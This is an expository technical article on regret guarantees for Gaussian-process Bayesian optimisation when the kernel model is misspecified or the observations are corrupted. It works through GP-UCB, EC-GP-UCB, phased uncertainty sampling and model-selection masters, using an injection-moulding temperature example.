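# Regret guarantees for Bayesian optimisation when the model is wrong or the observations are corrupted

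## What a regret guarantee for Bayesian optimisation assumes

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding the best input of an unknown function when every evaluation is slow, expensive or noisy. A learner fits a statistical model to the measurements so far, uses it to pick the next input, takes a measurement there and repeats. Common uses are robot control, environmental monitoring and tuning machine-learning programs. Since 2009 theorists have proved regret bounds, which are upper limits on how much the learner loses by trying inputs other than the best one. The bounds hold under assumptions about the function and the measurements, and the role of those assumptions is easiest to see in the derivation.

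Suppose an engineer can set the temperature of the plastic in an injection-moulding machine anywhere between 180 and 280 degrees and wants the highest share of usable parts. In each trial, the engineer runs the machine for an hour at one temperature and records the share of usable parts. This share varies from hour to hour even at a fixed temperature, because the raw material varies. The objective $f(x)$ is the true long-run share of usable parts at temperature $x$. In round $t$ the engineer chooses $x_t$ and observes $y_t = f(x_t) + \eta_t$, where $\eta_t$ is noise with mean zero.

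If the trials are also production, each hour at a poor temperature costs parts. The cumulative regret adds up these losses over $T$ rounds:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( f(x^*) - f(x_t) \big),$$

where $x^*$ is the best temperature. An engineer who experiments in a workshop and then runs the machine for years at one setting cares about the simple regret instead, which is $f(x^*)$ minus the value of the one input reported at the end. Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, use simple regret for a learner with a fixed set of data and cumulative regret for a learner who picks each input in turn.

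A bound on cumulative regret also bounds simple regret. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) point out in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* that the best of the $T$ inputs tried falls short of the optimum by at most the average regret, $R_T/T$. So if cumulative regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than $T$, the best value among the inputs tried converges to the optimum. But the engineer sees only noisy counts, not the regret, and may not know which trial was best. The engineer can instead report the setting from a round drawn uniformly at random, whose expected simple regret equals the expected value of $R_T/T$.

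### The model and the kernel class

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability model over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. The kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. The squared-exponential kernel is $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\ell^2)$. With a length scale $\ell$ of 20 degrees, the assumed correlation between the function's values at two temperatures is 0.995 when the temperatures are 2 degrees apart, 0.61 at 20 degrees and 0.01 at 60 degrees. The Matérn kernels have another parameter, $\nu$, which controls smoothness. Lower values of $\nu$ allow rougher functions, and the kernel approaches the squared-exponential as $\nu$ grows.

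After $t$ measurements the model has a mean and a variance for every input:

$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} y_{1:t}, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} k_t(x).$$

Here $k_t(x)$ is the vector of kernel values between $x$ and the inputs tried so far, $K_t$ is the matrix of kernel values among those inputs, $y_{1:t}$ is the vector of observations, and $\lambda$ is the noise variance the model assumes. Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020), in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, stress that this setting may differ from the variance of the real noise.

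Suppose $k(x,x)=1$ and the engineer measures one temperature $n$ times, with an average count of $\bar y$. The posterior mean there is $n\bar y/(n+\lambda)$ and the variance is $\lambda/(n+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$ and 99 measurements, the model predicts $0.99\,\bar y$ with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance depends on where and how often the engineer measured, but not on the readings, so a false reading changes the prediction without changing the stated uncertainty, which causes many of the problems in later cases.

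The guarantees of interest assume that $f$ is a fixed function in a kernel class, without requiring that it was drawn from the Gaussian process. The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of a kernel $k$ consists of weighted sums of the functions $k(x_i,\cdot)$ and the limits of such sums, and it contains every posterior mean. Its norm $\|f\|_k$ is larger for functions that are more irregular under the kernel. The kernel class is the set of functions in the RKHS with $\|f\|_k \le B$, where $B$ is called the norm bound.

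One consequence of the bound is easy to compute. If $k(x,x)=1$ everywhere, a member of the class satisfies

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le B\sqrt{2 - 2k(x,x')}.$$

For the kernel above, function values at temperatures 2 degrees apart can differ by at most $0.1B$. With $B = 0.5$, the share of good parts can therefore differ by at most 5 percentage points. A machine with a larger change over 2 degrees lies outside the class.

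Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, observe that for a large family of kernels, the class contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function, provided that $B$ is large enough. How restrictive the assumption is therefore depends almost entirely on $B$, which the learner has to know. If no bound is available in advance, Srinivas and colleagues suggest guessing $B$ and doubling the guess.

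A Bayesian version of the theory assumes instead that $f$ is a random draw from the known Gaussian process. Neither version is a special case of the other. Random draws are rougher than members of the RKHS, and their RKHS norm is infinite with probability one.

### GP-UCB and its bound

Srinivas and colleagues introduced the algorithm on which most of the later work builds, the Gaussian process upper confidence bound, or GP-UCB. In each round it selects

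$$x_t = \arg\max_x \; \mu_{t-1}(x) + \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x).$$

An input can win because its predicted value is high or because the model is still unsure about it. The multiplier $\beta_t$ is the confidence width. (Srinivas and colleagues write $\beta_t$ for its square.)

The derivation starts from a confidence statement: with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all inputs and all rounds at once,

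$$|f(x) - \mu_{t-1}(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x).$$

All the assumptions enter at this point. Bogunovic and colleagues use the width

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{s}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1} + \ln(1/\delta)\big)},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the real noise and $\gamma_{t-1}$ is a measure of the size of the class, defined below. The term $B$ covers functions as irregular as the class permits. The other term covers the noise, and it is valid only if the noise has mean zero given everything that happened before.

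Suppose the confidence statement holds. Then $f(x^*)$ is at most $\mu_{t-1}(x^*) + \beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x^*)$, which is at most $\mu_{t-1}(x_t) + \beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$ because $x_t$ maximises the upper bound. Since $f(x_t)$ is at least $\mu_{t-1}(x_t) - \beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$, the loss in round $t$, $f(x^*) - f(x_t)$, is at most $2\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$. The loss can therefore be large only where the model was uncertain, and measuring there removes some of that uncertainty.

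It remains to show that the uncertainty runs out. The maximum information gain $\gamma_T$ is the most that $T$ noisy measurements can reveal about a function under the GP model:

$$\gamma_T = \max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \tfrac12 \ln\det(I + \lambda^{-1}K_T) = \max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \tfrac12 \sum_{t=1}^T \ln\!\big(1 + \lambda^{-1}\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)\big).$$

The second form ties information to variance. Each $\sigma^2_{t-1}(x_t)$ lies between 0 and 1, and on that range it is at most a constant multiple of its own logarithmic term, so the sum of the variances is at most a constant times $\gamma_T$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then turns a sum of variances into a sum of standard deviations. In the form that Bogunovic and Krause use,

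$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_{t-1}(x_t) \le \sqrt{(2\lambda+1)\,T\gamma_T}, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad R_T \le 2\beta_T\sqrt{(2\lambda+1)\,T\gamma_T}.$$

Up to constants this is $\beta_T\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$. The width itself grows like $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$, so the bound for GP-UCB is of order $B\sqrt{T\gamma_T} + \gamma_T\sqrt{T}$.

### Information gain and the reference numbers

The bound is useful only if $\gamma_T$ grows slowly enough. Srinivas and colleagues showed that $\gamma_T$ is at most of order $(\log T)^{d+1}$ for the squared-exponential kernel in $d$ dimensions, and at most of order $T^{d(d+1)/(2\nu+d(d+1))}\log T$ for Matérn kernels. Later work sharpened both results. *A General $\widetilde{\Omega}(\sqrt{T\gamma_T})$ Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* (Ma and Scarlett, 2026) gives the exact rates as $(\log T)^{d+1}/(\log\log T)^d$ for the squared-exponential kernel and $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$ for the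 Matérn kernels.

The table shows these rates at $T = 10{,}000$ with every constant set to 1. If the loss in each round is at most 1, the total loss cannot exceed 10,000 whatever the learner does, so a bound above 10,000 is uninformative.

| Kernel and dimension | $\gamma_T$ | $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ | $\gamma_T\sqrt{T}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn, $\nu = 5/2$, $d = 1$ | 5 | 215 | 464 |
| Matérn, $\nu = 5/2$, $d = 2$ | 14 | 373 | 1,390 |
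| Matérn, $\nu = 5/2$, $d = 3$ | 32 | 562 | 3,160 |
| Matérn, $\nu = 5/2$, $d = 5$ | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Matérn, $\nu = 5/2$, $d = 10$ | 464 | 2,150 | 46,400 |
| Squared exponential, $d = 1$ | 38 | 618 | 3,820 |
| Squared exponential, $d = 2$ | 158 | 1,260 | 15,800 |

These are growth rates, not actual values. The squared-exponential kernel describes smoother functions than any Matérn kernel, and its larger entries at this $T$ come from the constants that the rates leave out. Within the Matérn family, the class does grow with dimension. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes the same pattern for other rough kernels, with good regret for smooth functions and much worse regret when smoothness is low and dimension is high.

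To compare theorems, we can use one set of reference numbers: $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, $\gamma_T = 25$, a loss of at most 1 per round, and constants and logarithmic factors equal to 1. The confidence width is then $\sqrt{25} = 5$, and the GP-UCB bound is $5 \times \sqrt{250{,}000} = 2{,}500$, or 0.25 per round. A bound of order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ would be 500, or 0.05 per round.

Omitting the constants makes the guarantee look stronger than it is. With the constants from the derivation included, and with $B = s = \lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the width is 8.4 and the bound is about 14,500, which is too large to be informative. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the bound falls to about 3,000. The original theorem had far larger constants. Srinivas and colleagues proved their RKHS result with a squared width of $2B + 300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta)$, where $B$ here limits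 the squared norm. At the reference numbers that gives a width of roughly 3,400, which is too large to use in practice. In their experiments they used the much smaller width from the Bayesian version, and the algorithm worked better when they divided the squared width by 5. The theorem does not cover an algorithm whose width has been reduced in this way, though it may do well in practice.

### Sharper analyses

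The factor of 5 between 2,500 and 500 could be a property of GP-UCB or a weakness of the proof. More elaborate algorithms reach $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ up to logarithmic factors. The earliest was SupKernelUCB in 2013, and later ones use experimental design or discard poor regions in batches. For GP-UCB, the standard bound stayed at $\gamma_T\sqrt T$, which for Matérn kernels is sublinear only if $d < 2\nu$. In the table, this bound stops being informative at the row for five dimensions.

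Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, closed part of the gap without changing the selection rule. Earlier analyses had treated $\lambda$ as a small constant independent of the kernel. They instead set it according to the kernel's smoothness and obtained regret of order $T^{(\nu+2d)/(2\nu+2d)}$ for Matérn kernels, which is sublinear in every dimension. With $\nu = 5/2$ and $d = 5$, the exponent is 0.83, and the bound at 10,000 rounds falls from 10,000 to about 2,150. The best possible exponent in that case is 0.75, which gives 1,000. They call their result nearly optimal, which is a fair description of the exponent but generous at this $T$, where the bound is still more than twice the best possible.

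Iwazaki (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, worked in the Bayesian version and tightened a different step, in which the derivation replaces the information the learner actually collects with $\gamma_T$, the most any learner could collect. This step is loose because GP-UCB soon concentrates its measurements near the maximum, where each new one adds little information. If all 10,000 measurements fell on one input, they would yield $\tfrac12\ln(1+10{,}000) \approx 4.6$ units of information at $\lambda = 1$, however large $\gamma_T$ is. Using this, Iwazaki proved regret of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors for the squared-exponential kernel and for Matérn kernels with $\nu > 2$ and $2\nu + d \le \nu^2$. A Matérn kernel with $\nu = 5/2$ meets these conditions in one dimension but not in two. The hidden constants depend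 on the shape of the random function near its peak, and the theorem does not bound the expected regret. *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret* (2025) separately analyses the same algorithm for noise-free measurements.

In October 2026, Ma and Scarlett proved a general lower bound on regret under the norm bound. For every non-constant continuous kernel on a compact domain, any algorithm has a worst-case expected regret of at least order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T/\log T}$. Their proof uses functions with a low peak in one of many possible places. The peak's height is about $s\sqrt{d_T/T}$, where $d_T$, the effective dimension, counts the directions in which the class can vary noticeably and equals $\gamma_T$ up to a logarithmic factor. At the reference numbers, with $s = 1$, the peak is 0.05 high. Ten thousand noisy measurements are too few to find it reliably, and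 missing it in every round gives a regret of $10{,}000 \times 0.05 = 500$. So even when every assumption holds, the worst-case expected regret on the reference problem is about 500, and failures of the assumptions add to it.

### How errors in the observations move the posterior mean

Suppose the recorded observation in round $i$ is $y_i + c_i$, where $c_i$ is an error on top of the ordinary noise. Let $c$ be the vector of these errors, with length $\|c\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}$. We want to know how far the errors can move the model's prediction.

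The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the observations, $\mu_t(x) = \sum_i w_i y_i$, with weights $w = (K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}k_t(x)$ that do not depend on the observations. The errors therefore shift it by $\sum_i w_i c_i$, and by Cauchy–Schwarz this is at most $\|w\|_2\|c\|_2$. To limit the weights, recall that $\sigma_t^2(x)$ is the expected squared error of the prediction under the GP model. That error has two independent sources. One is measurement noise passing through the weights, which contributes $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$. The other is the part of $f(x)$ that the measured inputs could not determine even without noise, and its contribution cannot be negative. Hence $\lambda\|w\|_2^2 \le \sigma_t^2(x)$, and

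$$|\tilde\mu_t(x) - \mu_t(x)| \;\le\; \frac{\|c\|_2}{\sqrt\lambda}\,\sigma_t(x),$$

where $\tilde\mu_t$ is the mean computed from the faulty observations. Bogunovic and Krause obtain the same inequality by a different route, inside the RKHS, where the last step uses the fact that no eigenvalue of $K_t(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}$ exceeds 1. Bogunovic and colleagues had earlier stated a weaker form, with the summed absolute size of the errors in place of $\|c\|_2$.

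The inequality is deterministic and holds whatever the source of the errors. A learner who knows an upper bound on $\|c\|_2$ can therefore repair the confidence statement by widening $\beta_t$ to $\beta_t + \|c\|_2/\sqrt\lambda$.

The length of the vector can differ greatly between errors of the same total size. An error of 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds adds up to 100, and its length is $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.0001} = 1$. One error of 100 also adds up to 100, but its length is 100. With $\lambda = 1$ and the reference width of 5, the small persistent error requires a width of 6, and the single large error requires a width of 105.

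That worst case need not occur. If all 10,000 measurements are at one temperature, either pattern of errors shifts the mean there by $100/10{,}001$, or about 0.01, because the model averages the measurements. The inequality gives a bound of 0.01 for the small errors, which matches the actual shift, but a bound of 1 for the large error, which is a hundred times too big. The large error shifts the mean much more where there are few other measurements to average it with. At a temperature with one measurement and no informative neighbours, it shifts the mean by 50, and the bound is 71. A learner who does not know where the large error fell has to allow for it being at such a temperature.

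### Where the guarantee can break

The derivation relies on the world at three points: the function class, the observations, and the input actually used.

The objective may lie outside the kernel class. The engineer may have chosen too long a length scale or too small a norm bound, or the objective may have a kink that no member of the class reproduces exactly. If some member is within $\varepsilon$ (the misspecification level) of the objective everywhere, the gap behaves like an error in every observation, and the vector $c$ of these errors over $T$ observations satisfies $\|c\|_2 \le \varepsilon\sqrt{T}$.

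The observations may contain errors whose mean is not zero, such as those from a counter that skips parts when it is hot or an operator with a reason to prefer one setting. Guarantees usually assume that the absolute values of these errors sum to at most a corruption budget $C$, which implies $\|c\|_2 \le C$, where $c$ is the vector of errors.

The input that takes effect may differ from the one the learner chose. For example, an engineer chooses 231 degrees, but the thermostat drifts and the machine runs at 234. Even if the measurements are uncorrupted and the function is in the assumed class, the loss is $f(x^*) - f(234)$, while the step that bounded the loss in each round covered only $f(231)$. Widening the confidence interval does not help, because even an engineer who knew $f$ perfectly would lose by choosing the top of a narrow peak when the temperature drifts.

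## An objective that the assumed kernel class can only approximate

Suppose the plastic begins to scorch at 230 degrees, and the share of usable parts falls by 9 percentage points between 230 and 232. The kernel class with $B = 0.5$ allows a change of at most 5 points over 2 degrees, so the objective lies outside it, and the proof of the confidence statement behind GP-UCB no longer applies. Bogunovic and Krause worked out what a learner can still guarantee when the objective is close to the class but outside it.

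They measure closeness by the largest gap in value. The objective $f$ has misspecification level at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$\min_{\|g\|_k \le B}\; \sup_x |f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon.$$

Let $g$ be the member of the class closest to $f$. In the scorching example, $f$ drops by 0.09 and $g$ by at most 0.05, so they differ by at least 0.02 at one of the two temperatures, and $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.02. Apart from $\varepsilon$, nothing about $f$ matters, so $f$ may have a much larger RKHS norm than $g$ or lie outside the RKHS.

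An observation is now $y_t = g(x_t) + m(x_t) + \eta_t$, where $m = f - g$ lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The value of $m(x)$ is the same every time the engineer measures at $x$, so averaging repeated measurements reduces the noise $\eta_t$ but not $m(x)$.

Regret can be measured on $f$ or on $g$. The engineer cares about the loss on $f$, which is what the machine produces, but the proofs are simpler for the loss on $g$. The maxima of the two functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and so do their values at $x_t$. The loss in one round therefore differs by at most $2\varepsilon$, and the cumulative regret by at most $2\varepsilon T$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 10,000 rounds, that is 200. Bogunovic and Krause use both measures interchangeably because their bounds already contain a larger term in $\varepsilon T$.

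The misspecification level $\varepsilon$ depends on the norm bound $B$. Over 2 degrees, a member of the class can change by at most $0.1B$. In the scorching example, raising $B$ from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore lowers the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ from 0.02 to 0.01, and at $B = 0.9$ these two temperatures no longer force any error. With a universal kernel, such as the squared-exponential, a large enough $B$ brings any continuous objective within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the class, so the condition excludes no continuous objective unless $B$ is fixed.

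### Earlier results for linear models

No such remedy exists for a linear model, which predicts the value of an option as a weighted sum of $d$ known features. If the true values are not such a sum, larger weights do not help. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves that every algorithm with regret of order $d\sqrt T$ on linear problems, the best possible, has regret proportional to $T$ on some problem in which a single option departs from the linear model.

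Their proof starts from a linear problem with about $\sqrt T$ options, in which each poor choice adds nearly 1 to the regret. An algorithm with regret of order $d\sqrt T$ can then make only about $d\sqrt T$ poor choices, so it tries at least one of the poor options only about $d$ times, however long it runs. They then raise the true value of that option until it is the best. With a probability that does not shrink as $T$ grows, the algorithm still tries it only a few times and incurs a fixed amount of regret in nearly every round. Linear learners are efficient because they do not try every option, so they can miss one whose value does not fit the linear model.

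The error in that proof is large enough to turn a poor option into the best one. Ghosh and colleagues also describe a problem with two settings, a low one with feature 1 and a high one with feature 2. A linear model with weight $\theta$ predicts the values $\theta$ and $2\theta$. Suppose the true values are $-2$ and $-1$, so that the high setting is better. Data from either setting point to a negative $\theta$, and for every negative $\theta$ the model ranks the low setting higher. OFUL, the linear counterpart of GP-UCB, settles on the low setting once its confidence interval for $\theta$ excludes positive numbers, and then loses 1 in every round. The nearest linear model, $\theta = -1$, is wrong by 1 at both settings, so the loss per round equals $\varepsilon$.

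As a remedy, Ghosh and colleagues proposed testing the model before relying on it. Their algorithm measures $d+1$ options $k$ times each, fits the linear model to $d$ of them and checks whether the model's prediction for the remaining option agrees with the measurements. If it does, the algorithm runs OFUL; otherwise it runs UCB, which ignores the features and learns about each option separately. The test works when most options depart from the model, but it is likely to miss a single deviating option among many.

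They tried this on search-ranking data from Yahoo, with user ratings from 0 to 4, 500 options and 50 features. With $k = 70$, the test correctly rejected the linear model, but only after 3,570 rounds of high regret while it gathered the data. With $k = 10$, it wrongly accepted the model, and the regret stayed high. On the same data, the best least-squares fit had an average error of 0.15 and a largest error of 0.67. No linear fit can have a largest error below the average error of the least-squares fit, so $\varepsilon$ lies between these two numbers. Dividing the ratings by 4 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1 gives a range of 0.04 to 0.17.

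### EC-GP-UCB: a wider confidence interval

If the engineer knows $\varepsilon$, the inequality for faulty observations gives a direct repair. The errors are now the values $m(x_i)$, and after $t$ rounds they shift the posterior mean at $x$ by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{t}\,\sigma_t(x)/\sqrt\lambda$. Bogunovic and Krause add this amount to the confidence interval. Their algorithm, EC-GP-UCB (for "enlarged confidence"), selects

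$$x_t = \arg\max_x\; \tilde\mu_{t-1}(x) + \Big(\beta_t + \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt t}{\sqrt\lambda}\Big)\sigma_{t-1}(x),$$

where $\tilde\mu_{t-1}$ is the mean computed from the actual observations and $\beta_t$ is the ordinary width.

The extra term multiplying the standard deviation grows with $t$ because the errors may all have the same sign, but the interval itself need not grow. If the engineer makes all $t$ measurements at one temperature and $\lambda = 1$, the standard deviation there falls to about $1/\sqrt t$, so the product of the two approaches $\varepsilon$.

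The regret bound follows as before, with the new width in place of the old one. The part that comes from $\beta_t$ adds up to the usual bound for GP-UCB. The rest is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon\sqrt T}{\sqrt\lambda}\sum_{t=1}^T \sigma_{t-1}(x_t) \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon\sqrt T}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{(2\lambda+1)T\gamma_T} \;=\; 2\varepsilon T\sqrt{(2 + 1/\lambda)\gamma_T}.$$

The total is of order $B\sqrt{T\gamma_T} + \gamma_T\sqrt T + \varepsilon T\sqrt{\gamma_T}$. An analysis that used only the summed size of the errors, $C = \varepsilon T$, would give the much larger term $C\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$ instead of the last term.

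At the reference numbers, an error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ adds $0.01 \times 10{,}000 \times 5 = 500$ to GP-UCB's existing 2,500. The extra 500 is 0.05 per round, five times the model error. The table repeats this calculation for other values, with $\lambda = 1$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Extra width after 10,000 rounds | Misspecification term $\varepsilon T\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ | Total with the usual 2,500 |
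|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 50 | 2,550 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 500 | 3,000 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 0.15 | 15 | 7,500 | 10,000 |

The bound stops being informative at $\varepsilon = 0.15$. Errors between 0.04 and 0.17, the range for the Yahoo data, would contribute between 2,000 and 8,500 to the bound. The omitted constants matter here, as they do without misspecification. With $\lambda = 1$, including them raises the contribution at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ from 500 to about 1,730.

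More data reduce only part of this loss. Per round, the usual term is $\gamma_T/\sqrt T$ and the misspecification term is $\varepsilon\sqrt{\gamma_T}$, so the two are equal when $T = \gamma_T/\varepsilon^2$. With $\gamma_T$ held at 25 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 250,000 rounds. Beyond that point the guarantee improves little, and the theorem still allows an engineer who reports the setting from a random round to fall, in expectation, about 5 percentage points short of the best share of usable parts. Because $\gamma_T$ grows with $T$, the bound on the loss per round eventually rises. For a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 5/2$ in one dimension, going from 10,000 to a million rounds multiplies $\gamma_T$ by about 2.2 and raises the misspecification term from 0.05 to 0.07 per round.

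The bound also depends on $B$ through the term $B\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$, which is $500B$ at the reference numbers, so raising $B$ from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 100. If that lowers $\varepsilon$ from 0.02 to 0.01, as it might in the scorching example, the misspecification term falls from 1,000 to 500. An engineer who is unsure about $B$ does better under this bound to choose it somewhat too large, provided that the larger class comes closer to the objective.

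### Why an optimistic method needs to know ε

An engineer who does not know $\varepsilon$ could run ordinary GP-UCB with width $\beta_t$ and hope that the analysis tolerates the error. Bogunovic and Krause show where it breaks down. In the usual proof, the upper bound at the best input $x^*$ is at least the true maximum, and the upper bound at the chosen input is higher still. With a model error, the upper bound at $x^*$ may be too low by $\varepsilon\sqrt{t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x^*)/\sqrt\lambda$. The loss in round $t$ is then at most

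$$2\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x_t) + \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt t}{\sqrt\lambda}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x_t) + \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt t}{\sqrt\lambda}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x^*).$$

The terms with $\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$ are harmless because measuring at $x_t$ reduces the uncertainty there. But the learner may never measure at or near $x^*$, so $\sigma_{t-1}(x^*)$ need not shrink. If it stays at 0.1, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 1$, the last term adds up to about 670 over 10,000 rounds and about 670,000 over a million. EC-GP-UCB avoids this problem because its selection rule adds the allowance at every input, including $x^*$.

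This gap in the proof does not show that GP-UCB does worse than EC-GP-UCB. OFUL does fail in the two-setting example, but its loss of $\varepsilon$ per round is no larger than the EC-GP-UCB theorem allows. Still, GP-UCB has no guarantee here. Overestimating $\varepsilon$ restores a guarantee but loosens the bound. If an engineer enters 0.05 when the truth is 0.01, the bound is valid, but its misspecification term is 2,500 instead of 500 because the wider interval leads to more exploration of poor temperatures.

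The engineer can seldom calculate $\varepsilon$ for a real machine, but an error from the learner's own computation is easier to bound. In *Bayesian Optimization on Networks*, Li, Sanz-Alonso and Yang (2025) search for the best location on a network of connected lines, such as a road system. To save computation, they approximate the kernel on a mesh of small segments and bound the resulting misspecification with results from numerical analysis. Their theorem also covers objectives of unknown smoothness, and they extend the theory to Thompson sampling, which draws a random function from the posterior and measures the objective where that function is highest. In experiments on a synthetic network and a telecommunication network in New York, kernels designed for the network did better than kernels based on straight-line distance.

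### Phased GP Uncertainty Sampling: elimination without knowing ε

The uncontrolled term in the failed proof is the uncertainty at an input the learner has neglected. Bogunovic and Krause's main algorithm, Phased GP Uncertainty Sampling, neglects no input that might still be the best. It works in episodes, starting with an episode length of $m = 1$ and with all inputs in play:

1. Start from the GP prior, without any data.
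2. Take $m$ measurements, each at the remaining input with the largest $\sigma$.
3. Compute the posterior mean from these $m$ measurements and give every remaining input the interval $\tilde\mu(x) \pm \beta\sigma(x)$, where $\beta$ is the ordinary width for a correct model.
4. Drop every input whose upper end lies below the highest lower end among the remaining inputs.
5. Double $m$ and go back to the first step with the inputs that are left.

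Ten thousand rounds allow 13 complete episodes, the longest with 4,096 measurements, and part of a fourteenth. Since $\sigma$ does not depend on the readings, the engineer can schedule all of an episode's temperatures in advance.

Knowledge of $\varepsilon$ does not enter any of these steps. The intervals may therefore be wrong, and step 4 may drop the best input. The proof limits how much this can cost, and it begins with the uncertainty at the end of an episode. The algorithm always measures where $\sigma$ is largest, and measurements never increase $\sigma$. So the largest remaining $\sigma$ is at most the average of the $m$ values at which the algorithm measured, and the sum of those values is at most $\sqrt{(2\lambda+1)m\gamma_m}$. Hence, for every remaining input,

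$$\sigma_m(x) \le \sqrt{\frac{(2\lambda+1)\gamma_m}{m}}.$$

The model error shifts the mean by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt m\,\sigma_m(x)/\sqrt\lambda$. Substituting the bound on $\sigma_m$ cancels the factor $\sqrt m$, and the shift is at most

$$a = \varepsilon\sqrt{(2 + 1/\lambda)\gamma_m}$$

at every remaining input. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\gamma_m$ at its reference value of 25 and the constant set to 1, $a$ is 0.05. The restart in step 1 makes this cancellation simple, because the same $m$ measurements determine both the uncertainty and the possible shift.

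Suppose that $g$ has its maximum of 0.90 at 231 degrees and equals 0.84 at 225 degrees. In the worst case, the model error lowers the prediction at 231 to 0.85 and raises the one at 225 to 0.89. Once $\beta\sigma$ is below 0.02 at both temperatures, the interval for 231 lies entirely below the interval for 225, and the algorithm drops the best temperature. A temperature where $g$ is below 0.80 could not displace it, since two shifts of 0.05 can reverse a difference of at most 0.10. In general, the algorithm keeps the input whose interval has the highest lower end, because that interval's upper end is higher still. If that input displaces the best one, its value under $g$ is within $2a$ of the best.

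The inputs that survive an episode, which can be measured in the next one, are worse than the best survivor by at most $2a$ plus a multiple of $\beta\sqrt{\gamma_T/m}$. The second term shrinks as the episodes get longer. Summing over all episodes gives the same regret bound as for EC-GP-UCB up to logarithmic factors, and the usual bound when $\varepsilon = 0$.

Each elimination can lower the best remaining value by another $2a$, so 13 eliminations could in principle lower it by $13 \times 0.10 = 1.3$, which is more than the largest possible loss. The proof therefore has a misspecification term of order $\varepsilon T\sqrt{\gamma_T}\log T$. Because the engineer doesn't know $\varepsilon$, the logarithm may raise the 500 in the guarantee to $13 \times 500 = 6{,}500$. The actual loss would be that large only if the errors favoured a worse survivor by nearly the full margin in one episode after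 another.

Each restart also discards all earlier measurements, and in its early episodes the algorithm measures at temperatures that a method like GP-UCB might abandon quickly. Bogunovic and Krause report no experiments with any of their algorithms, so we can't tell from their paper how much this worsens performance in practice. They took the idea of phased elimination from Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz's algorithm for linear models. In each phase, that algorithm has to compute how to spread its measurements to minimise the largest variance, which is difficult when the model has infinitely many features. Bogunovic and Krause's algorithm instead measures wherever $\sigma$ is largest, which is enough for the proof.

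### Several guesses at once, when the available inputs change

The temperatures available to the engineer may change from hour to hour. For example, a batch of plastic that scorches easily might rule out everything above 225 degrees. Bogunovic and Krause treat this as a contextual problem, in which each round's set of allowed inputs is drawn independently from the same distribution. Regret then compares the chosen input with the best one allowed in that round. Phased elimination is hard to adapt to this case because it needs a fixed set of inputs. EC-GP-UCB works with changing sets but needs the value of $\varepsilon$.

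Their solution is to run several copies of EC-GP-UCB with different guesses of $\varepsilon$, and to let a master algorithm decide in each round which copy chooses the input. The master comes from Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL*. Each copy has a candidate regret bound, which is true if its guess is at least as large as the real $\varepsilon$. With constants set to 1, the bound for a copy with guess $\hat\varepsilon$ after $n$ rounds of its own is

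$$\min\{\gamma_T\sqrt n + \hat\varepsilon\sqrt{\gamma_T}\,n,\; n\}.$$

The master always plays the copy with the smallest candidate bound. This keeps the bounds within 1 of each other, so if they all hold, the total regret is roughly the number of copies times the bounds' common value.

To detect a false bound, the master compares the copies' rewards. If a copy's bound is true, its average reward plus its candidate regret per round, with an allowance for noise, should be at least the best achievable average. Any other copy's average reward, minus its own allowance, is a lower limit on that best average. If the first value is below the second, the master permanently drops the copy with the false bound. The comparison requires all copies to face the same distribution of allowed inputs. If one copy played mostly on days with good plastic, its higher rewards would not be evidence that another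 copy's bound was false.

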